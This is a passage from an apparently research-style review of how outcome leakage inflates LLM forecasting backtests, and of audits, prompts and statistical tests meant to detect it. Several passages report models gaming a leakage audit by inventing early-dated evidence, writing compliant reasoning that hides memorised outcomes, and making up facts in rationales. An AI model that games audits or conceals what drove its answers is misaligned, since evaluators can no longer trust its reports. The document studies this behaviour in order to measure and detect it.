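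In the disability benefits appeal, Joyce Hargress asked a federal appeals court to overturn a refusal by the Social Security Administration. The model first gave her a 0.00 probability of winning, and every claim in its explanation was leaked. After checking, it listed five new claims on matters such as the standard of review and the court's habit of deferring to the agency's judges. Its forecast rose to 0.15, the same number TimeSPEC gave.

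This rationale is surely better. Zhang and colleagues read 0.15 as legitimate uncertainty, which would be right if about one in seven such appeals succeeds. But they give no success rate for these appeals, so 0.15 might also be a leaked answer of 0.00 that the model raised to fit a more cautious argument. Moving the forecast from 0.00 to 0.15 hardly changes the Brier score, which rises from 0 to 0.0225.

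### Whether lost accuracy measures inflation

Zhang and colleagues propose that the change in accuracy after cleaning shows how much of the original score was due to leakage. The score was 0.002 lower on court cases, 0.080 lower on salaries and 0.102 lower on stocks with checking without search than with a date instruction alone. They expected this order because court decisions rest largely on old precedent, while nobody in December 2019 could foresee the pandemic.

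The change in accuracy, however, reflects more than inflation. Cleaning removes leaks but may also remove fair evidence, and TimeSPEC's searches add new evidence. On salaries, TimeSPEC cut leakage from 58.5% to 12.8% but raised the score from 0.635 to 0.695, which would make the inflation negative by this measure.

No one has counted the legitimate claims that TimeSPEC discards. Audits of filters tend to check only what gets through. In *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing forecasters on past events, a model checked 10,000 search results that had passed a date filter and flagged 137 as containing facts from after the cutoff date. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no further leaks in a sample of 1,000 others. Because this audit covered only results that had passed the filter, it can't show how many legitimate pages the filter discarded.

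A more independent test is to compare a model's scores with its scores on outcomes it can't have learned. *TEMPO* did this for the three tasks. These are its scores for Qwen3.5-35B:

| Task | Date instruction only | TimeSPEC | Unknowable outcomes, date instruction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stocks** | 0.690 | 0.590 | 0.497 |
| **Salaries** | 0.558 | 0.656 | 0.549 |
| **Courts** | 0.675 | 0.811 | 0.647 |

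On stocks, the model scored 0.193 better on outcomes it might have learned, and TimeSPEC removed about half of that advantage. *TEMPO* treats scores above those in the last column as forecasting from fair evidence, but those scores could equally reflect memories that no claim mentions. On salaries and court cases, the model had almost no advantage to remove, and TimeSPEC raised its score.

These comparisons are rough because the control questions differed from the main ones. The stock controls came from early 2026, while the main stock questions came from the pandemic crash. The salary controls were 26 deals in baseball, ice hockey and American football, while the main set was all basketball. The model might also have learned the control outcomes. *TEMPO* puts the model's cutoff at about February 2026, but Zhang and Stadie could date it only to the year 2026. The control gap is better evidence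 of inflation than the accuracy lost in cleaning, but neither gives a reliable figure for it.

### Invented facts and wrong dates

The audit checks when a fact could first have been known, not whether it is true, as specified in the checking prompt. This matters because models make things up, and the complete rationales printed in *TEMPO* contain some clear examples.

One question required a model to rank five energy companies as of 1 December 2019. The model's rationale quoted closing prices for all five from 29 May 2020. *TEMPO* describes these as the actual later prices, but they can't be. Compared with the November prices in the same rationale, they imply that Chevron rose 4.3%, the least of the five, though it actually had the best return, and that Halliburton rose 8.4%, the most, though it actually came third. The model broke the rule about dates, but the later prices it quoted were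 made up, so they could improve its score only by luck.

In a rationale about the basketball player Patty Mills, the model cited a nonexistent $52 million contract for another player. The audit counted this as a leak too. The model forecast $11 million a year for Mills, who signed for $6.04 million.

An audit can also make the reverse error and flag a claim that isn't leakage. In another rationale for Mills, the audit flagged the claim that he was 33 when he became available, because his birthday fell nine days after the as-of date. But anyone who knew his date of birth could have worked that out, so the claim was not leakage by definition. The audit did not flag TimeSPEC's wording, which said he would turn 33 that August.

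The most serious error in these examples is a missed leak. In *Luther v. Berryhill*, another disability case, the as-of date was 4 June 2018, the day the result became public. A rationale written with search included the claim that the Ninth Circuit appeals court had reversed the denial of Luther's benefits. This appears to be the outcome, but the claim was dated 1 April 2018, and the check accepted it. The check found only one leak in that rationale, a ruling in a different case.

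When given only a date instruction, the model instead described the Eighth Circuit upholding the refusal that August, and gave Luther a 30% chance. *TEMPO* treats this as a real later event that misled the model. But the Eighth Circuit decision contradicts the Ninth Circuit ruling, so the model probably invented it. The audit thus scored the rationale with invented rulings as 50% leaked and the one that apparently contained the real answer as 20% leaked.

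Even a careful check would miss later information in some official data, such as the enrolment figures that registries update after a cancer trial ends. Fezzi found that these figures supplied about three-quarters of the skill above chance in a standard statistical forecast of whether trials would finish. Auditors can catch such updates simply by downloading the registry's history and comparing each field as first entered with its current value. In a claim-by-claim audit, they would need to do this for every database that the sources draw on.

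### Knowledge that never becomes a claim

An audit of claims can't detect knowledge that the rationale leaves out. *ForeSci* (2026) tests AI agents on judgements about the future of AI research, and its audit looks for uniquely identifiable later developments that an answer presents as already existing. *ForeSci* states that its results describe only leakage that appears in the answers and that contamination from training "remains unmeasured".

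How much an audit misses depends partly on where its claims come from. If it checks only the claims the forecaster lists, as in one of Zhang and colleagues' two accounts, it misses any late fact that appears only in the reasoning. The instructions forbid the forecaster to use unlisted facts, but this works only if the forecaster obeys, which is what the audit is meant to test. The version of TimeSPEC in *TEMPO* also extracts claims from the reasoning, which is clearly safer.

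Even an audit that extracted every claim would miss leaked knowledge that the rationale doesn't state. Two of the *TEMPO* cases could be examples. In *Luther v. Berryhill*, TimeSPEC reasoned about an unrelated labour dispute over the reprimand of an administrative judge, but still gave Luther a 75% chance of winning. She won, and the leakage rate was 0.0%. For Mills, the model trained in *TEMPO* forecast $6 million, within 1% of the real figure, even though its evidence put his scoring average at 8.3 points a game instead of the actual 10.8. Neither rationale explains why its forecast was so good, though luck could explain either one. The $6 million forecast was the middle of the $5–7 million range given in the rationale.

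Training a model to pass the audit could make this worse. An early version of *TEMPO* rewarded a mixture of accuracy and low leakage. Within 50 training steps, the model was inventing vague, safe-sounding evidence with early dates, and its reasoning cited 53% of the facts it listed, down from 88%. The final version stopped this by also rewarding the model for citing evidence, listing enough of it and reasoning at reasonable length.

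Training still gives the model a less visible incentive to use outcomes it remembers and keep them off its list of facts. It could have learned the outcomes of the training questions earlier, and once its listed facts are clean, it earns more for accurate answers. There is no direct evidence that the model did this, but the audit used in training couldn't have prevented it.

Measured leakage can also be low because a model is confused about which period it is supposed to answer from. *Forecasting With LLMs* found that strengthening one internal feature of a Qwen model reduced its measured leakage partly for this reason.

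### Choosing facts with the outcome in mind

A forecaster that knows the outcome can score much better just by listing only the early facts that point to it. In the bridge example, suppose that each of the four encouraging facts from February doubles the odds that the bridge will reopen in time, and each of the four discouraging ones halves them. Starting from even odds, a forecaster that weighs all eight ends up at 50%, while one that lists only the encouraging facts gets odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. When the bridge reopens, the first forecast has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second about 0.003.

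Shapley-DCLR for the second forecast is zero, and the influence scores are correct because the four facts did move the forecast from 50% to 94%. The leak is in the omission of the other four facts, which the audit misses because it covers only the facts in the rationale.

The same thing can happen earlier, when a model writes the search queries. A model with leaked knowledge of the vaccine may search harder for good news about Moderna than about its rivals. In TimeSPEC's clean rationale, the evidence on Moderna was a strong recovery in its share price, while the evidence on Becton Dickinson, which came last, was about corporate governance. A search unaffected by leaked knowledge could have produced the same list. To tell the difference, an auditor would need facts from before the as-of date, collected by someone who didn't know the outcome, and would have to compare the ones the forecaster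 used with the ones it left out.

### A baseline that already contains the outcome

The influence scores have a further weakness. When Zhang and colleagues re-run the model on subsets of the claims, their published prompts omit the as-of date and the instruction not to use later knowledge, both of which are in the original forecasting prompt. For yes-or-no questions, the prompt contains only a request for the probability of yes, the question and the chosen claims. For stocks, it contains a request for a ranking by expected return but doesn't name the period.

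A model that remembers the outcome can therefore use that memory in every run, including the baseline run with no claims. The table shows the effect on the bridge example, where claim A is the leaked report from May and claim B is the fair one from January.

| | No claims | A alone | B alone | Both | Influence of A | Influence of B | Shapley-DCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original example** | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
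| **Model remembers the outcome** | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.67 |

In the second row, memory already puts the forecast at 0.95, and the claims together account for only 0.03. Shapley-DCLR hardly changes, because it is a ratio and the size of the movement cancels out. If claim A had been a fair claim with the same small effect, Shapley-DCLR would be zero even though the forecast came almost entirely from memory.

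Such small movements also make the ratio unstable. If the model's answer for A alone were 0.96 instead of 0.97, each claim would have an influence of 0.015, and Shapley-DCLR would drop from 0.67 to 0.50. A change of wording might easily shift an answer by one percentage point.

Auditors could publish the no-claims forecast next to Shapley-DCLR, since they already have to run it. If a model answers 95% without any evidence and forecasters at the time put the chance at 40%, that gap is a reason to check for leaked knowledge. It isn't proof, because the model may also have legitimate background knowledge that those forecasters lacked. Auditors could also add the as-of date to the subset prompts, but this would help only if the model can disregard later information when told to.

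## Experiments that tell a model to disregard what it knows

Researchers often try to prevent leakage by instructing the model to "use only knowledge available before January 1, 2023", for example. Li and colleagues call this simulated ignorance. If it worked, researchers could run backtests on almost any resolved question, even with the newest models. To test it, they told models to ignore outcomes that could have been in their training data, then compared the resulting forecasts with forecasts of outcomes that couldn't have been in that data.

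### Nine models on Metaculus questions

The questions came from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus, and the paper reports 477 of them in one place and 470 in another. About 200 had resolved before April 2024, the earliest training cutoff among the nine models, so every model could have learned the outcomes. The others were supposed to have resolved after January 2025, the latest cutoff. Each model answered with and without the date instruction, both directly and after reasoning step by step. The instruction always set the as-of date to 1 January 2023.

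If the models could disregard what they knew, they should have scored about equally well on the older and newer questions. Without the instruction, their average Brier score was about 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones. (The paper's table implies that the models were given the instruction for these scores, but the scores fit the paper's other results only if they were not.) The instruction closed 48% of the gap overall, with 91% closed on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because models memorise heavily reported events such as elections more thoroughly.

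Without a date instruction, step-by-step reasoning made forecasts worse on the older questions and better on the newer ones. Li and colleagues suggest that a direct answer lets the model simply retrieve a memorised outcome, and that writing out reasoning disrupts this. With the instruction in place, step-by-step reasoning didn't narrow the gap any further:

| | Gap, direct answer | Gap, step by step | Rationales with no later facts |
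|---|---|---|---|
| **Three reasoning models** | 0.086 | 0.097 | 98.8% |
| **Six other models** | 0.064 | 0.067 | 98.2% |

The three reasoning models, which developers trained to reason at length before answering, had larger gaps and slightly cleaner rationales than the other six. Li and colleagues think this training rewards a model both for following instructions and for being right, so a model that has memorized an outcome can earn both rewards by writing compliant reasoning that leads to the memorized answer. A simpler explanation is that these three models have memorized more outcomes. The other six include OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model with less room to store them.

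### The audit of the rationales

GPT-4o checked the rationales on the older questions for facts from after the as-of date. Human reviewers checked a sample of 36 and agreed with it on 34 (94%). That is good agreement, but the difference between 98.8% and 98.2% is surely too small for this audit to show that reasoning models hide leaks better. GPT-4o's stated cutoff is October 2023, so it might also miss an undated fact from early 2024.

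If the audit is roughly right, though, the rationales it flagged can't explain the gap, because they made up at most 1.8% of all rationales. Even if each one had turned a score of 0.25 into a perfect 0, the average score would have improved by less than 0.005. Almost all of the advantage on older questions came from forecasts whose rationales the audit did not flag.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of similar questions. In the first pair, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine a 4% chance. For one between Israel and Lebanon by 1 January 2025, it cited a report of 25 November 2024 that a deal was close, multiplied a 70% chance of a deal by a 60% chance that the deal would hold, and answered 45%. The ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon happened. Li and colleagues conclude that the same style of reasoning worked only where the model already knew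 the outcome.

The Lebanon question is a poor example of ignorance. The report it cites came out almost two years after the as-of date, and the question's deadline is no later than Gemini's listed cutoff, so the model could have seen the outcome in training. The Ukraine forecast is also less striking if it was made about a month before the deadline, as the paper states, because almost anyone would have given a low probability by then. But the instruction set the forecast date a year before the deadline, and the rationale also covers a whole year.

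In the second pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023. Its rationale stated that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the accession, which they did that March. Its 67% forecast on the Artemis Accords, where it had no outcome to recall, was wrong. This pair shows how much knowing the outcome helps, but the leak is visible in the NATO rationale. Of the four examples, only the Ukraine forecast could contain a hidden leak.

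### Difficulty, distance and recency

To check whether the newer questions were harder, Li and colleagues scored the forecasts that Metaculus users made in the first two weeks after each question opened. The users scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, a difference of 0.011. With the date instruction, the models' gap between older and newer questions was still about 0.07 on average, so difficulty explains little of it.

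Another problem with the design is that every question had the same as-of date, 1 January 2023. The older questions resolved within about 15 months of that date, but most of the newer ones resolved at least two years after it. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would have to forecast much further ahead on the newer questions, so it would probably do worse on them even without leakage. The human scores don't correct for this because the human forecasters started from the date each question opened.

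Comparing the models' scores with the human users' gives better evidence on whether the models used later knowledge. With the instruction, the models scored 0.13 on the older questions according to one figure in the paper, or about 0.17 when calculated from the gaps. Both are much better than the users' 0.232, even though many users had months of news from after January 2023 and a model that followed the instruction would have used none. On the newer questions, the models only matched the users. It is hard to see how they did so well on the older ones without some kind of later knowledge.

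That knowledge may not have been of the outcome itself. Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September, scored 0.204. The two were about equal on later questions, so general ability doesn't explain the difference. Li and colleagues argue that recency doesn't either, because both models faced the same questions at the same distance from resolution. But recency depends on how far each question is from the model's own cutoff, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had up to three more months of relevant news.

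Each model's scores also worsened sharply around its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Such a sharp change is harder to explain by recency, whose effect should fade gradually. However, this evidence comes from quarterly averages for two of the nine models, and Zhang and Stadie prove that a gap in scores alone can't distinguish recency from leakage.

### Whether later background counts as leakage

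Suppose the model in the bridge example was trained on data up to April 2025, including a report that the builders had taken on a second crew. The data doesn't show whether the bridge reopened, but it includes information that nobody could have had on the as-of date, 1 March. Whether this is leakage depends on what the backtest is for.

If the aim is to reproduce a forecast from 1 March, the report is evidence leakage. *OracleProto* requires the model's own knowledge to end by the date from which it forecasts. That rule excludes everything DeepSeek-V3.2 learned about 2023 and 2024, whether or not it included the outcomes. If the aim is to find out whether the model already knew the answer, the report is only background, and using it is recency. Zhang and Stadie's formal definition treats information from text after the as-of date as leakage, but their experiment with planted documents counts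 later reports as a source of recency once the outcomes have been removed.

The table shows how each explanation for a better score on the older questions bears on Li and colleagues' conclusions.

| Source of the advantage | Did the instruction fail? | Did the model already know the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| **Remembered outcome** | Yes | Yes |
| **Background from after the as-of date** | Yes | No |
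| **Less distance from the as-of date** | No | No |

The study gives good reason to think the instruction failed, mainly because the models did so much better than people who had more recent news. That is enough to support Li and colleagues' advice against relying on such instructions in backtests.

Li and colleagues also claim that the reasoning merely rationalised a known outcome, which requires the case in the first row of the table. A model that knew only later background could actually reason from it and still write a rationale with no datable leak. Remembered outcomes probably played a part, given the sharp changes at the cutoffs and other research in which written reasoning left out what had driven the answer. But the clean rationales fit either explanation, and Li and colleagues didn't test whether changing the reasoning would change the forecast.

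### Questions with a known earlier answer

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tests the instruction on three sets of questions, all with a known correct answer for a model that follows it. The factual set includes questions such as who is president of the United States, with a date limit in 2022. The semantic set covers the older meanings of words, such as "TikTok" in 2010. The counterfactual set includes the question of which year Tokyo will host the Olympics, with a date limit in 2018. The right answer is 2020, because nobody could foresee the pandemic that moved the games to 2021.

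Averaged over three models, the instruction worked on 82.5% of the factual questions and 70.0% of the semantic ones, but on only 19.2% of the counterfactual ones. To name an earlier president, a model only has to replace one remembered answer with another. To say when the Olympics would be held, it has to ignore the pandemic, which the question doesn't mention, and work out what would have happened without it. Forecasting is most like the counterfactual questions, because evidence leakage in a forecast is equally indirect.

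Even the high success rates don't show that a model has set its knowledge aside. On the factual and counterfactual sets, the researchers gave the model two options and counted a success whenever the instruction made it switch. A model that knows the true answer can succeed by using that knowledge to pick the other option.

Reasoning models did much better on the counterfactual set. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70–72% of the questions, compared with 13–15% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model and so presumably much of its knowledge. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found larger gaps in reasoning models, but the tasks differ. Reasoning can help a model work out that the instruction calls for the answer 2020. In a forecast, the instruction doesn't call for any particular probability, so the model has no similar target.

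The form of the reasoning also affects the results. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models write one sentence restating the date limit, then one recalling dated facts relevant to the question. Under strict marking, this raised GPT-4o's success on counterfactual questions from 51% to 66%. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step lowered its success to 25%, perhaps because open-ended reasoning brought up later events.

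These rates depend heavily on the set-up. Using the earlier paper's instruction and a filtered version of its questions, Asai and colleagues found that GPT-4o changed its answer 57% of the time, compared with 14% in the earlier paper.

Telling a model to ignore later information can also make its answers useless. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the share prices of large technology companies a year after the as-of date. It used only prices the model could recall when asked directly, and counted any answer within 3% of the true price as leakage. The instruction cut GPT-4o's leakage from 86.6% to 7.2%, but the average gap between its answers and human analysts' forecasts rose from $72 to $491, although most of these shares traded below $400. Part of the drop in leakage therefore came from absurd answers. The instruction did less damage to Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose leakage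 fell from 36.2% to 5.9% while its answers moved only slightly further from the analysts' forecasts.

On other tasks, the instruction sometimes failed to reduce leakage. When Liu and colleagues asked for the exact date of an event a week after the as-of date, the instruction cut GPT-4o's leakage from 67% to 38%, but Gemini's stayed at about 97%. When they asked for notable research papers, GPT-4o named papers from after the as-of date slightly more often with the instruction than without it. Zhang and Stadie also cite work by Lopez-Lira and colleagues in which instructions failed to suppress recall.

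### Wording, position and training

*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* compares different ways of giving the same instruction. "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" produced less leakage than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and putting the instruction before the question worked better than putting it after. Since the date limit was the same each time, the researchers conclude that models respond to the wording and don't check each fact against the date. Rephrasing the instruction could therefore change a backtest's score.

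Their remedy, temporal critique fine-tuning, trains a model to check whether answers use information from after a given date. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, receives a question, a date limit and an answer. It explains which parts of the answer the public couldn't have known by that date and judges the answer right or wrong. The researchers then train a smaller model to write these criticisms. In the test, the smaller model answers new questions without writing a criticism first.

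They trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and measured leakage on two tasks, one asking for the dates of events and the other for facts on a Wikipedia topic:

| | Event dates: before training | After | Wikipedia facts: before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 76.8% | 0.8% | 21.8% | 14.0% |
| **Qwen2.5-14B** | 69.8% | 5.8% | 23.3% | 11.8% |

The paper reports average reductions of 42 and 38 percentage points, which combine a large drop on event dates with a modest one on Wikipedia facts. Every event in the date test happened after the date limit, and the prompt allowed "I don't know" as an answer, so a model that always gave that answer would have had a leakage rate of zero. The paper doesn't report whether the trained models could still date events from before the limit.

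The Wikipedia results are smaller but more convincing. Accuracy rose by 4–5 points, so the models weren't just withholding facts. The attention to dates also mattered. When the researchers trained the 7B model only on criticisms of factual errors, it leaked 22.0% of the time, about as much as before training.

None of these tests involved forecasts, which require a probability even when "I don't know" would be the honest reply. This training, like that in *TEMPO*, could also teach a model to hide later facts while still using them. Liu and colleagues warn that their benchmark could help people train models to conceal their use of future knowledge, and they recommend it mainly for testing.

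### Asking a blinded copy

People can't unlearn a fact to see what they would have decided without it, but a language model can ask a copy of itself that was never given the fact. Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, using decisions such as whether to approve a loan. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 descriptions with and without the applicant's race and gender, and compared the models' answers.

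Telling the models to ignore race and gender reduced some biases between groups, but moved individual answers further from those the models gave without seeing race and gender. For GPT-4.1, the average distance, measured on a log-odds scale, rose from 3.85 to 4.64. Asking the model what it would have decided if it hadn't known raised the distance to 9.24. Even showing it a redacted description later in the same conversation left the distance at 7.25. Giving the redacted description to a fresh copy and passing its answer back worked better. The models mostly adopted that answer, and the distance fell below its starting level.

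Liu and colleagues found a similar effect when models checked their own answers for later information. Leakage after the check was 21.3% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked its answers within the same conversation, and 0.1% when a fresh copy checked them. Using a fresh copy is not always practical, since fresh copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro failed to produce a usable revision about 40% of the time.

A blinded copy could help with leaks that reach a forecast through its prompt, such as the facts that TimeSPEC repeats to the forecaster. Christian and Mazor's results suggest that it would be better to delete those facts and start with a fresh copy. But the copy has the same weights as the original model, so it would retain any outcome learned in training, such as the bridge reopening on 12 June.

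Removing names and dates from the question may not hide the outcome either. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) gave the model gpt-6-luna undated economic data and headlines from 147 different months. The model named the month in 81% of queries and could estimate that month's consumer confidence index to within 2.2 points on average. But when the researchers built a forecasting system on the same model, the system's forecasts didn't repeat the model's recall errors, which suggests that the forecasts didn't depend on recall.

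Other methods try to remove the influence of memory directly. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, run a model twice for each word it writes, once with the financial data for the decision and once with a prompt designed to bring out whatever it remembers about how the share performed. They then subtract part of the second run's word scores from the first run's, and subtract more when the model seems to remember that particular date. Across five models, this cut simulated profits for 2010–2020 by up to 67%. For the three larger models, results for 2025, after their training cutoffs, changed little. The method requires access to the scores behind every word, so outside researchers can't use it on most commercial models.

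*DatedGPT* (2026) trains a separate model from scratch for each cutoff date, using only text from before that date. This keeps later facts out of the weights, so the models don't need to be told to ignore them. But each was trained on only about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), far fewer than today's leading models, so their forecasts are weak evidence of how well those leading models would do without leakage.

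## Comparing accuracy before and after the training cutoff

Researchers can also look for leakage without reading any rationales. They compare a model's accuracy on questions that resolved before its training cutoff with its accuracy on later questions, whose outcomes can't be in the training data, and treat a drop as leakage. Li and colleagues used this kind of comparison to test date instructions. Zhang and Stadie show that the size of the drop doesn't measure leakage, and that there can be leakage without a drop.

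### Recency can look like leakage

A backtest score reflects skill, recency (the fair advantage of fresh background knowledge) and leakage. Scores can fall after the training cutoff both because the model's background knowledge becomes stale and because the outcomes are no longer in its training data.

To find out how large a gap could arise without leakage, Zhang and Stadie ran the usual check where leakage should have been impossible. They took yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench and, for each of five flagship models, kept only those that resolved at least 30 days after the model's cutoff. They split each model's questions at the middle date and compared the two halves. To allow for differences in difficulty, they scored each forecast by how much it improved on the forecast of the people using the market or forecasting site:

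(*c* − *y*)² − (*p* − *y*)²

Here *c* is the crowd's probability, *p* is the model's and *y* is the outcome. A higher score is better. If the crowd gives a bridge a 70% chance of reopening, the model gives it 80% and it does reopen, the score is 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05.

All five models did better on the earlier half. The gap was between +0.044 and +0.061 for GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.5, and was statistically significant for all four. MiniMax-M3's gap was only +0.017, which was not significant. The usual check would therefore have indicated leakage in four models on questions whose outcomes they couldn't have memorised.

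MiniMax-M3 also had the latest cutoff, so its questions covered the shortest period, from March to July 2026. When the researchers restricted all the models to that period, every gap was between +0.001 and +0.017, and none was significant. GPT-5.5's gap fell from +0.061 to +0.008. The researchers conclude that the gap depends on how long a period the questions cover, not on the model. This is probably right, although each of the five 95% confidence intervals includes a gap of +0.04. The mix of questions may also have changed over time. Either way, remembered outcomes didn't cause the gaps.

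### Why more questions don't help

Zhang and Stadie prove that no amount of backtest data can separate recency from leakage. Let *m* be the model's average Brier score on questions that resolved before its cutoff. Let *m*₀ be its honest score, the average it would have got on the same questions using only legitimate information. The inflation *B* is the difference:

*B* = *m*₀ − *m*

The theorem assumes that leakage never makes the expected score worse before the cutoff and has no effect after it. It assumes nothing about recency. Under these conditions, the same forecasts, outcomes, dates and crowd forecasts are compatible with every value of *B* in the interval

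0 ≤ *B* ≤ 1 − *m*

The argument has four steps:

1. The backtest gives *m* but not *m*₀, because nobody can observe the forecasts the model would have made without the leak.
2. After the cutoff there is no leakage, so the observed score is the honest score. But recency can make honest scores differ before and after the cutoff, so the later score doesn't determine *m*₀.
3. Choose any fraction *t* from 0 to 1 and suppose that *m*₀ = *m* + *t*(1 − *m*). This lies between *m* and 1, so it is a possible Brier score. It implies an inflation of *t*(1 − *m*), which is never negative. It breaks neither assumption and leaves every observed forecast and outcome unchanged.
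4. As *t* goes from 0 to 1, *B* takes every value from 0 to 1 − *m*. No other value is possible, because the inflation can't be negative and a Brier score can't exceed 1.

More questions would give a more precise value of *m*, but *t* could still be anything from 0 to 1.

Suppose a model forecasts whether each of 200 closed bridges will reopen on time, and half of the questions resolved before its training cutoff. On these, it gives a probability of 80% to the bridges that reopened on time and 20% to the others. On the later questions, it gives 60% and 40%. (Real forecasts would sometimes be on the wrong side of 50%, but this keeps the arithmetic simple.) Its Brier score is 0.04 on the earlier questions and 0.16 on the later ones.

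The model's training data may have included detailed local news from before the as-of dates that showed which of the earlier repairs were going well, but much less news about the later ones. Alternatively, the data may have contained equally little background on all 200 bridges. From that background alone, the model's forecasts would have been 60% and 40% throughout, but the data also included reports from after the as-of dates, which moved each of the earlier forecasts halfway to the outcome.

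| | Observed score before cutoff | Honest score before cutoff | Score after cutoff | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Better background** | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0 |
| **Leaked reports** | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

Every forecast and outcome is the same in both histories, so we can't use the scores to tell which one is true. The theorem would even allow an inflation of 0.96 here, which is implausible. If we assume the honest model would have done no worse than answering 50% every time, the upper limit falls to 0.21, which is still consistent with both histories.

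Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage. If the model had scored 0.16 on both sets of bridges, the earlier set might have been harder, and leakage might have lowered the model's score on it from 0.25 to 0.16.

A drop in accuracy after the cutoff can also disappear when researchers reword the questions. For *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 exam-style questions based on mathematics and physics papers. Eight models were, on average, about 2 percentage points more accurate on papers from after their cutoffs than on earlier ones. But when the task was to fill in words missing from the papers' abstracts, accuracy mostly fell after the cutoff, by up to 2.3 points on a sample of the same papers and by 3.5–5.3 points on an earlier collection tested with older models.

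They also took 40 papers that were certainly in the training data of OLMo2, an open model, and estimated which training documents had most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the written ones, so the model seems to have relied much less on its memory of the paper when answering the written questions. Zhang and Stadie suggest that rewording reduces the inflation itself by making memorised information harder to use. That would make a reworded test fairer, but equal scores before and after the cutoff still couldn't show how much leakage remained.

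Similar accuracy before and after the cutoff is even weaker evidence that a model wasn't using memorised outcomes when the later sample is small. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, criticise studies that report results mainly from the training period and add a few later months as a check. With so few later observations, even a large difference in accuracy could go undetected. If there are enough later data to detect a difference, the study should use those data for its main result.

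### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

To measure leakage, researchers need some outside information about what the honest score would have been. One source is the cutoff date. Honest performance should change gradually, because a model with a 1 December cutoff has nearly as much background on a question that resolves on 10 December as on one that resolves on 20 November. Its memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff. A sudden worsening there would therefore be a sign of leakage. The statistical method is called regression discontinuity, and it measures the jump

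*J* = Brier score just after the cutoff − Brier score just before it

If the honest score is continuous at the cutoff, *J* equals the leakage just before it. Few questions resolve on any one day, so researchers compare averages over longer periods, such as 90 days on each side. The longer periods can let some of the effect of recency back into the estimate, so researchers also have to check for a trend. Li and colleagues' comparison, which found sharp changes around two models' cutoffs, is a rough version of this test.

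The comparison also depends on having the right cutoff date. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and used an algorithm to find the event dates at which their accuracy dropped. Claude Sonnet 4 had a declared cutoff of January 2025, but its accuracy dropped twice, at February 2023 and December 2024. It refused to answer nearly half of the questions about events between those dates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a single drop at September 2023, ten months before its declared cutoff.

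*Dated Data* (2024) found similar mismatches in earlier models and traced them to old text in newer web crawls and failures to remove duplicate documents. Training data can also include small amounts of information from after the published cutoff. Paleka and colleagues note that this cutoff may cover only the main training text, not the user preference data that developers collect afterwards. If a model's knowledge fades in stages, a test at the published cutoff may find only a small part of the leakage.

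Even with the right date, *J* can be too small for two reasons. Some outcomes are practically settled before they are official, such as an election with decisive polls, so a model can do well just after its cutoff without any leakage. Reports of events in the last days before the cutoff may also have come too late to enter the training data.

Leakage can also affect questions whose outcomes the model never saw, because it can make the model more likely to answer yes or no in general. In Zhang and Stadie's experiment with planted leakage, the jump was 0.052, about twice the true average inflation of 0.024.

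The jump measures leakage only near the cutoff. To estimate leakage on older questions, a researcher would have to fit a curve to the scores from after the cutoff, which leakage doesn't affect, and extend it backwards. Zhang and Stadie tried this with GPT-4o on coding problems. For one version of the model, the estimated correction for leakage ranged from −0.105 to +0.172, depending on which curve they used and which period they fitted it to. They therefore reported only the jump.

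### Using a matched clean model

The other source of outside information is a control model that can't have learned the outcome of any question in the test. Researchers give both models the same questions and compare how much their scores change across the target model's cutoff. This method is called difference-in-differences:

*B* = change in the target's Brier score − change in the control's Brier score

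Suppose the target's score worsens from 0.10 before the cutoff to 0.22 after it, while the control's worsens from 0.18 to 0.23. The changes are 0.12 and 0.05, so the estimated inflation is the difference, 0.07. The control's lower initial accuracy doesn't affect this estimate because the method uses only the changes. If the mix of questions differs between the two periods, the researchers first have to reweight the scores to make the periods comparable.

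The comparison depends on the assumption that both models' scores would have changed by the same amount without leakage. If the control is too weak to benefit from recency, its score will change too little, and the method will count the target's benefit from recency as leakage. If the control benefits more than the target, the method will hide leakage. Researchers can't fully check this assumption because they can't observe how the target would have scored before the cutoff without leakage. They can check whether the two models' scores move together after both cutoffs, and whether the method wrongly finds leakage at dates when nothing should change.

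A well-matched control model is hard to find because its cutoff must fall before all the questions, so that it can't have learned the answers in training. The target's cutoff falls among the questions, so the control's background knowledge is already becoming outdated while the target's is still current. Even without leaked knowledge, the two models' scores would be unlikely to change by exactly the same amount.

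With an estimate of the average inflation, the correction is simple:

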